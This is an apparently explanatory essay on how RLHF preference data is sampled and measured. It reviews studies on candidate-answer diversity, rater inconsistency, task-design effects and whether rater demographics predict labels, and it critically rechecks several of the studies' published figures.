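The cleanest way to compare raters is to give many of them the same prompt and answers, which PRISM did not do. The drawback is that people then judge answers to questions they might never ask. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. Some conversations open with a set prompt and others with one the rater writes, and raters write all the later prompts. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, enough to see how opinions differ on the same question.

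### Answers that nobody gets to choose

The candidate answers are a third sample, and it can fail even when the raters and prompts are good. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 40 of 100 raters want the religious reply, but the model writes two secular ones, one long and one short. The raters can only say which length they prefer. A group with no religious members but the same taste in length would produce identical data. However representative the raters are, the developer can't learn from this data that some wanted a religious reply, and the reward model gets no direct evidence about how to score one.

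To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the US. This survey was separate from the Community Alignment dataset, which 3,603 raters labelled later.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and had them translated. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, each with four answers. One of the four was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced. Most sets of answers concerned one of two contrasts that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values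 to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

A secular or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a contrast was the average of their choices. In all five countries, the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in every direction.

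Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. When the models wrote in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of the people's scores. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

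The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high on both contrasts as the lowest-scoring models. It does not mean that people disliked the models' answers 59% of the time, since someone who always chose balanced answers could fall outside the 41%. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the Llama default, which removes some of the evidence that people like ordinary model answers. Chance also widens the spread among people, because a typical person saw only about 14 prompts on the two contrasts. If everyone picked at random among the three prepared answers, scores based on seven choices each would have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores vary much less by chance because they are based on hundreds of answers.

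The second finding doesn't depend on these scores. Raters usually see at most four answers, so Zhang and colleagues checked sets of four from each model. Between 60% and 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no survival answer. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer.

If answers come up independently, and a model gives a traditional one with probability p, then

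chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

A p of 4% gives 15%. Zhang and colleagues tried three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and found that more randomness did not reliably bring in more values. A model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to write each of four kinds of answer. Four independent draws would include any particular kind 68% of the time, whereas four draws that never repeated a kind would always include it.

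In practice, the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction made the model express those values more often overall, as well as spreading them across more sets. If 60% of sets contain a traditional answer, then at least 15% of all answers are traditional, compared with about 4% under independent draws.

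To test whether this helps training, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first had independent answers from one Llama model, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge marked the answer that better fitted the value as preferred. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value, using three kinds of fine-tuning and a method that only adds examples to the prompt. The same judge compared the steered models with the originals.

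Models fine-tuned on the first two datasets beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for varied answers was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models in the usual way.

These tests used no human labels. The judge's choices matched hand labels on 86% of comparisons for the secular–traditional contrast and 78% for the other. As Zhang and colleagues argue, using one judge throughout is fair for comparing the three datasets because its errors affect them all. But the judge chose answers based on one value only, whereas a person also weighs accuracy, length and tone. The tests show that ordinary answer sets can fail to reveal even a strong, consistent preference. They don't show how much a developer would learn from real people's weaker, more mixed preferences, or whether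 users would like the resulting models better.

### Are varied answers a fair sample?

Answers written to contrast with each other are an unrepresentative sample, because they include many that the model would rarely give. Developers usually want labels on the kind of answers their chatbot will produce. Putting opposed values side by side may also make people seem more divided than they would be over two ordinary replies. The model also writes the "traditional" answer, and if it writes a caricature, religious raters may reject it even though they would have welcomed a better one.

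The mix of answers can also distort the count. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer any secular reply to a religious one, and 40 prefer the reverse. If raters see one of each, the secular reply wins 60 to 40. If they see two equally good secular replies and a religious one, the secular replies get 30 votes each and the religious reply wins with 40. A developer who turns these choices into pairs would record the religious reply beating each secular one 57% of the time (40 votes to 30), when only 40% of people prefer it. Community Alignment may have this problem, because raters chose among three varied answers and a Llama default on each opening prompt. Given how Llama usually answers, the default will often resemble the secular answer.

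Ordinary sampling is no safer on this point, since it tends to produce several similar answers and at most one unusual one. It also represents only what the current model tends to write. This makes it suitable for checking the chatbot as it stands but not for finding out what else people might want, just as a restaurant can't discover a demand for vegetarian food by asking customers to rank its steaks.

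Pollsters can correct a deliberate imbalance by weighting, but a developer can't easily weight these answers because nobody knows how likely an instruction to "represent diverse values" is to produce a given answer. The Llama default in each opening set is a partial substitute. Because it is an ordinary draw from a known model, the developer can measure how often people prefer an answer that the model would not normally produce. Further comparisons between pairs of ordinary answers would show whether a reward model trained on the contrasting answers also predicts people's preferences when the differences are smaller, as they will be when the chatbot is in use.

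## What a preference label measures

A developer can show varied answers to the right raters and still record something other than their preferences. One rater misreads an answer, another misses a mistake in it, and a third clicks without caring which is better, yet all three may produce the same label. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded label and the judgment the developer wanted to capture.

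### Comparing two long answers

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps, which Eckman and colleagues describe in a 2024 paper. A person has to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and choose the option that fits that judgment. Each step can go wrong when a rater compares two long answers.

Suppose a user asks whether to choose a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage, and two models each reply with 600 words. A rater needs about five minutes to read both replies, and also has to understand the instructions. Survey respondents often skip instructions and rarely open definitions, especially when they think they already know the word. Most raters will think they know what "helpful" means, so they may not read the definition they are given.

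Next, the rater needs to remember how mortgages work and, by the end of the second answer, what the first one said. A rater who has forgotten a useful warning in the first answer can't credit the answer for it. The rater must then weigh different qualities, such as fuller coverage of the risks in one answer against a clearer recommendation in the other. Two careful people may weigh these differently, and so may the same person on different days.

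The rater has to choose one of the options on the screen. If a tie isn't one of them, a rater who finds the answers equally good must still pick one answer, and so must a rater who thinks both are dangerous.

Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway participants and partly to reduce fatigue. PRISM is therefore weaker evidence about how people judge long answers.

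### Shortcuts and missing opinions

Satisficing means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of working carefully through all four steps. The mortgage rater might read only the opening paragraphs and choose the answer with neater headings. Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer, and a labelling session can last much longer than a questionnaire.

Order effects occur when the sequence of items or options changes people's responses. A rater who has just read a very hateful post may find the next one mild by comparison. Similarly, an excellent pair of chatbot answers could make the next pair look poor.

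A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. One example from labelling is a PRISM participant who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

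A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. One PRISM participant scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The participant may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such scores still carry some information, because they reflect things the person cares about.

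The qualities people say they value in a chatbot may also be a poor guide to which model they choose. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities matter in a chatbot, and later which qualities had led them to choose a particular model. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated, although the topics, the models or the task design could partly explain this.

Measurement non-invariance means that the same question measures different things in different groups. If one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they may choose different replies to a message about a bereavement, even if they agree on which reply is more informative and which is more supportive. Asking everyone again would not reveal the problem, because both groups could give the same answers as before.

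### How task design changes labels

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the design of the labelling screen affects the labels people give. The researchers randomly assigned 917 American members of Prolific to five versions of a tweet-labelling task, so differences between the groups of raters are unlikely to explain the results. Every group labelled the same tweets and read the same definitions.

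| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

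Raters who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often, probably because they could tick one box and move on, while separate screens made raters answer each question. In the last two designs, raters applied each label less often when they did that task second, perhaps because they were tired.

Beck and colleagues found a larger order effect in an earlier experiment, which Kern and colleagues summarise. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

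Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of small language models on the labels from each of the five designs and tested them on new tweets with labels from all five. For offensive language, average accuracy across the two classes ranged from 77% to 80%. The models trained on one-screen labels were the least accurate, and their predictions agreed less with those of the other models. Eckman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that separate screens produce better training data.

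The results don't fully support that conclusion. Four of the five designs in the combined test used separate screens, which puts models trained on one-screen labels at a disadvantage. On hate speech, those models were slightly more accurate than the ones trained on two-screen labels with offensive language first. The experiment shows that task design changes the labels and the models trained on them, but it can't show which design is best without a correct answer for each tweet.

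The position of the answers can also affect preference labels. Suppose 10% of raters choose whichever answer is on the left without reading, and 70% of the rest, who read carefully, prefer answer A. If A is always on the left, it wins 73% of comparisons. If the developer randomises the positions, it wins 68%. Randomising stops the left-hand answer from gaining an advantage, but it doesn't recover the preferences of the raters who didn't read.

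Offering a "don't know" button could reduce forced guesses, but raters may not use it. In one tweet-labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of raters chose it, and the overall mix of labels stayed the same. Nearly all the raters may have had an opinion, or those without one may have been reluctant to admit it.

Developers must also decide whether raters score each answer or choose between answers. Kirk and colleagues used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" because scores show how strong a preference is, and researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that scoring takes more mental effort and adds noise, and that two people may use the scale differently.

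Scoring answers and choosing between them can favour different answers. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A rater might give a cautious medical answer the higher score but choose a friendlier one when forced to pick. PRISM's participants only gave scores, so its data can't show how often this happens. A developer could find out by randomly assigning raters either to score the same pairs of answers or to choose between them.

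### When confidence hides mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether overall ratings reflect accuracy. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did.

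The second group also had trouble judging accuracy separately from general quality. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of the answers for factual errors and found that crowdworkers missed more of them in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

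The correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall score was 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that confidence caused the high scores. The comparison of missed errors is stronger evidence, though it depends on the researchers' own checks being correct.

The effect may differ for the chatbots of 2026. They make fewer obvious mistakes for a confident tone to hide, but their remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so raters may rely more on tone. Agreement with a user's views can also compete with accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people more often prefer answers that match those views.

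### When the same rater gives different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters are inconsistent by looking for cases in which one rater had judged two very similar items. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

Their second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 American raters each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Of 673 pairs, 240 (35.7%) were inconsistent.

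Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and answers. The rest differed in wording, nearly always in the answer, and some of those answers may have deserved different scores.

Other PRISM figures don't fit the 19.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues report that similar pairs differed by 23.7 points on average, and that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of them. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to bring the overall average to 23.7. The cases they examined in detail differed by only 35 points.

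A robustness check in the appendix covers 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, so the average and the typical participant's rate probably come from this larger group. These pairs may mostly be different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently. Participants scored up to four answers to each of 8,011 opening prompts, which makes up to six pairs per prompt, or up to about 48,000 in total.

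The PluriHarms figure has a clearer problem: its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in substance. In one pair, one prompt was about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details it keeps on pupils. Such differences are unsurprising because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful.

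Ghafouri and colleagues count 240 cases as "inconsistent", but raters were right in about 106 of them by the definitions in the paper's own appendix, because they scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Without those cases, the inconsistency rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give better evidence. On these, 16.7% of responses differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. A reader could still see a difference between the two, since one prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power.

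#### What the unstable scores mean

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in PRISM where a participant had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They labelled 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts such as inattention, and one as a real but unsettled preference. They had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among PRISM's other ratings.

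The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about the answer. They could imagine none for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants saw other answers on the same screen. A plain greeting might score 10 beside a much warmer one and 100 beside a broken reply. If the participant who gave 10, 50 and 100 was using the slider to rank the answers on each screen, those preference labels could be sensible. Checking the other answers on each screen would test this.

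Random labels can also be harmless. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, raters will split about evenly and the reward model will correctly give both greetings the same score. If 60 of 100 people don't care and 40 prefer A, about 70 will choose A. Removing the 60 would make the preference look unanimous. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes, but a developer who wants to know how strongly a population prefers A should count indifferent people.

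#### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters who were more consistent than average gave PluriHarms prompts harm scores 13 points higher than the other raters did. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments.

This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The measure divides how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random. A rater who notices real differences between prompts on one theme can therefore seem inconsistent.

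Strict raters also have less room to vary. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a stricter rater would score each one 40 points higher. Since the scale stops at 100, the strict rater's scores are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 200 for the lenient rater and 16 for the strict one, although they agree about which prompts are worse. Dividing by each rater's general variation only partly corrects for this, because a strict rater may still give harmless prompts scores near 0. The 13-point gap could therefore arise because strictness reduces measured inconsistency, even if inconsistency doesn't make raters permissive.

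The most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives a lower figure. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11 prompts. The headline figure may be the sum of these two counts, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

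Some verdicts would probably change if the researchers split the raters at random, but they don't report that comparison. Li and colleagues filled the dataset with borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of prompts to fall near the middle of their harm scale. If the more consistent raters are also stricter, their panels will call more of these prompts harmful even if everyone rates carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. Their evidence shows that some scores are unstable, but it doesn't establish how many preference labels are meaningless.

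### Separating error from disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers and split evenly. Fifty may firmly prefer each answer, or all 100 may be guessing. Asking them again would distinguish these cases, because raters with a firm preference would not switch, while about half of those guessing would. If 20 switch, the simplest explanation is that about 40 are guessing and 60 have a firm preference.

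The framework from Chew and colleagues extends this idea to several sources of variation at once. A label depends on the view that raters share about an item (μ), a rater's own lasting departure from that view (δ), the difficulty of the item (β), the rater's general habits (ρ) and passing noise (σ). For preference labels, each source calls for different data:

| Source of variation | Example | Data that would reveal it |
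|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The two answers are almost equally good | Several raters on the same pair |
| A rater's habits | One rater usually picks the longer answer | The same raters on many of the same pairs |
| Passing noise | A tired rater overlooks a mistake | The same rater on the same pair, at another time |
| A real difference in view | One rater reliably wants a religious reply and another a secular one | The same raters on the same pairs more than once, with reasons |

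Most preference datasets lack overlap between raters, repeat judgments by the same rater, or both. In PRISM, few people judged the same answers. In PluriHarms, all raters judged the same prompts, but no one judged the same prompt twice, so a rater's lasting opinion about one prompt can't be distinguished from a momentary slip.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and explained their judgments. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

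Raters often disagreed with each other on ambiguous items but stood by their own readings. These items had about nine times the odds of a label that differed from the consensus, but lower odds of a rater later rejecting their own label. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretation describes the task better than a single shared truth.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The ambiguous items were identified partly from the pattern of labels, so disagreement on them is unsurprising. The test for individual interpretation is whether differences between labelers, and between particular pairs of people, are larger than differences between items. In the review round, the differences between items were larger than both. The biggest differences were in how strictly people judged the explanations, and with only four raters, one unusually strict person could have a large effect.

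Repeat labels can be cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters are less likely to remember their first choice. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is too few to judge individuals precisely. A rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 65% to 95% of 20 repeats. Small numbers of repeats are more useful for estimating the consistency of the whole dataset than for deciding which raters to remove.

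### Raters under strain

Noise from raters' temporary states usually averages out over many raters, but not if many of them are in the same state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. A chatbot trained on their labels might then validate distressed users too readily.

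Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The share of all labels favoring that answer would then rise by 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the reward model would score the validating answer 0.12 higher than the alternative.

The effect on the chatbot depends on the strength of the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. A score difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the validating answer by 1.13 at a penalty strength of 1, and by 3.3 at a strength of 0.1. These figures assume ideal training, and nobody has measured the 20% or the 15 points.

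The paper contains no data from raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, whose work may differ from comparing chatbot answers. The paper describes a planned pilot study that will measure the emotional style of answers from three versions of an open model. It acknowledges that the pilot can test whether the measures work but not whether raters' states caused any difference. It suggests controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

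### Why representative raters are not enough

A representative sample reproduces the answers that people in the population would give to the task, including their mistakes. Suppose answer A sounds confident but contains an error, and answer B is accurate. If everyone checked both answers, 45% of users would prefer A and 55% would prefer B. But a fifth of those who would prefer B don't check, and choose A because it sounds more certain. A then receives 56% of the labels (45% + 11%).

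Even a perfectly representative sample of users, or a survey of every user, would give this result. The reward model would score A 0.24 above B when it should score A 0.20 below B. To correct the error, the developer would have to change the task, for example by giving raters more time, reliable sources or a separate question about accuracy.

A representative sample doesn't prevent people from interpreting the question differently. Suppose that in each of two equally large groups, 70% find answer A more informative than answer B, and 40% find it more supportive. If the first group takes "helpful" to mean informative and the second takes it to mean supportive, A receives 70% of the first group's labels and 40% of the second's. The overall figure of 55% measures neither how many people find A more informative nor how many find it more supportive. The groups also appear to disagree by 30 points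 even though their views are the same, and a researcher comparing them could easily mistake a difference in how they understood the question for a difference in what they value.

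## How much rater demographics explain

Some apparent disagreements between demographic groups come from how people read the question, but others are real. To judge how much the real ones matter, a developer choosing raters needs to know whether groups differ on average, how much of the variation between individual raters group membership explains, and whether knowing a rater's group helps predict that rater's label. Groups in the same dataset can differ on average even though membership explains very little of the variation and barely helps predict labels.

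### How a small effect can reverse a majority

Suppose 30% of a population belongs to one group and 70% to another. In the smaller group 55% prefer answer A, and in the larger group 45% do, so overall support for A is 48%. The averages differ by 10 percentage points. The share of the variance in labels that group membership explains is

share explained = g(1 − g) × d² ÷ (q(1 − q))

where g is the smaller group's share of the population, d is the gap between the groups and q is overall support for A. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1² ÷ (0.48 × 0.52), or 0.8%.

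Knowing each rater's group also improves prediction only slightly, from 52% correct when always guessing B to 55%. But a developer who recruits only from the smaller group will find that most raters prefer A, and the reward model will score A 0.20 above B instead of 0.08 below it.

These results are compatible because the bias grows in proportion to the gap, while the share of variance explained grows with the square of the gap. Halving the gap to 5 points halves the possible bias but cuts the share explained to a quarter, about 0.2%. Even when groups differ, knowing a rater's group may not improve predictions at all. If support for A were 40% in one group and 30% in the other, the best guess would be B for everyone.

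The 0.8% is also low because single labels are noisy. Suppose A is a type of answer, such as the longer one, and raters' long-run rates of choosing it have a standard deviation of 11 points. The same 10-point gap would then explain about 17% of the lasting differences between people. Anyone who says demographics explain little therefore needs to specify whether they mean differences between labels or between people.

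### Offensive comments and polite emails

Much of the evidence concerns offensive language. For part of the POPQUORN dataset, introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 Americans each rated about 50 Reddit comments from a set of 1,500, on a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Pei and Jurgens recruited the raters through Prolific to match the US population on sex, age and race.

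Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters on average, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels. In another part of the study, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails. Those with a college degree gave scores 0.15 points lower than those with only a high school diploma. Rewriting the emails to be more polite raised the average score from 2.8 to 3.6, an increase more than twice the largest demographic gap.

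Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, question how certain the offensiveness results are. The original analysis allowed some comments to be more offensive than others, but it did not allow some raters to be stricter than others. It therefore treated 50 ratings by one strict person almost like ratings by 50 strict people. Maurer and colleagues repeated it with a separate baseline for each rater:

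| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error in the original method | Standard error with rater baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters, compared with Asian raters | +0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hispanic raters, compared with Asian raters | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Aged 30–34, compared with over 65 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Non-binary raters, compared with men | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The gaps barely changed, but the standard errors more than tripled, and none of the differences remained significant. Given the design effect, the 13,036 ratings were only as informative for comparing groups as about 1,000 independent ones.

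This doesn't show that the groups judge alike, because the gap between Black and Asian raters could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.50 points. The table also compares every racial group with Asian raters, who probably numbered only about 20, judging from the standard errors. The gap between Black and White raters is 0.29 points, and a rough calculation from the same figures puts its standard error at about 0.10, so it would probably have remained significant.

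An average over a whole dataset can also hide disagreement about particular texts. Maurer and colleagues describe earlier research by Sap and colleagues, where more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores than other raters did to anti-Black statements, but higher scores to texts in African American English. If a dataset contained equal numbers of the two kinds of text, and the gaps were −0.5 and +0.5 points, the average difference would be zero even though conservative raters scored both kinds differently from other raters.

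### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduces safety ratings of chatbot conversations, with detailed information about the raters. In one part of the data, 104 people judged nearly all of the same 350 conversations, so a gap between groups can't be due to seeing different conversations. But the number of raters limits how precisely groups can be compared. If raters' individual rates of calling a conversation unsafe had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 26 would have a standard error of at least 4 points, however many conversations they judged.

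*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a far larger project that Prolific ran with 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries and first overall.

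But ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in win rates could move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would shift between random groups of the same size. Ethnic and political groups had about as many comparisons as the age groups but smaller shifts, which suggests that chance did not produce the whole age effect. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age effect may reflect differences in what older and younger people asked about.

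Some preferences between answers seem to vary little with demographics. *HumT DumT* (2025) measures how human-like the tone of an answer is and finds that people generally prefer a slightly less human-like tone. In PRISM this preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also found stable judgments, this time about advice. They wrote 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. Each dilemma had two possible actions, one of which showed more of a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. For each dilemma, ten raters from a pool of 550, most of them British or American, judged which action was preferable.

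Support for the trait differed by at most 2 points between men and women, and by at most 4 between English and American raters. Age groups differed most on empathy. Raters aged 18 to 34 favoured the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% in the older groups. Being under 35 explains only about 0.15% of the variance in those choices, so calling the rates consistent is fair. A pool of only under-35s would still overstate support for the empathetic action by 4 or 5 points.

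These rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so differences in opposite directions could cancel out, as in the example of conservative raters. Each dilemma had only ten raters, which is too few to check for differences within individual dilemmas. Raters also judged what a person should do rather than which of two chatbot answers was better written or more useful, so the study doesn't rule out age differences of the kind HUMAINE found.

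### Predicting an individual rater

Inferring how one person will behave from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. If older people on average prefer cautious answers, a particular 70-year-old may still dislike them. Zhang and colleagues found that people within each of five countries differed widely.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their starting model had a separate component for each rater, fitted to that person's own labels. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they put raters into random groups of the same sizes.

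The demographic groups did no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the average score was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. No difference was significant for any attribute.

This is a demanding test because the starting model already used about 22 labels per rater. Once researchers have fitted a model to a rater's own choices, adding the rater's gender may not improve its predictions, even if women and men differ on average. But a developer deciding whom to recruit doesn't yet have those choices.

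In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict each person's rating, using five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES, that covered 2,614 American raters. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. The study also tested predictions for raters whose labels were not in the training data.

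Demographics somewhat improved predictions for raters who were in the training data, but giving each rater an identification number improved them much more. Using demographics as well as the identification number didn't improve predictions substantially further. Demographics barely helped with predictions for new raters.

Detailed demographic profiles can improve predictions by identifying individual raters. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can learn her habits from her profile. Predictions improved most for raters with unique profiles and did not consistently improve for those who shared a profile with many others. The model had mostly learned about particular people rather than about age, gender, race or education.

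That is good evidence against simulating a person from a demographic description, but weaker evidence that groups have the same average ratings. The test scored whether the model predicted the exact rating, so a group difference that left the most likely rating unchanged would hardly show up. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that dataset characteristics and model design may explain the conflict.

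### Attitudes, expertise and experience

Age or sex may predict raters' choices mainly because it correlates with their attitudes. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people want a chatbot to be cautious. People who want caution choose answer A 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time, whatever their age. Older people will then choose A 60% of the time and younger people 50%. The age gap is 10 points, while the gap between people with different attitudes is 50. A pool that matches the population's ages could still contain too many people who want caution.

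Maurer and colleagues found some support for this in four datasets of hateful or offensive text. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. In a third, which covered several countries, they split the raters randomly into two halves and found that one characteristic, how much raters valued care (protecting others from harm), had a clear effect in both.

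In the fourth dataset, the most reliable predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing a particular comment and whether the rater thought a site should remove it. Those questions are so close to "Is this comment toxic?" that answering them partly repeats the labeling. They also don't help a developer choose raters in advance, as questions about general attitudes might. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention research on sexist text in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics.

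Expertise is easier to observe when a task has right answers. On POPQUORN's reading test, people with graduate degrees scored 6 points higher out of 100 than people with only a high school diploma. This analysis had no baselines for individual raters either, so the gap may be less certain than reported. A developer who needs careful readers can give applicants a reading test instead of relying on their degrees.

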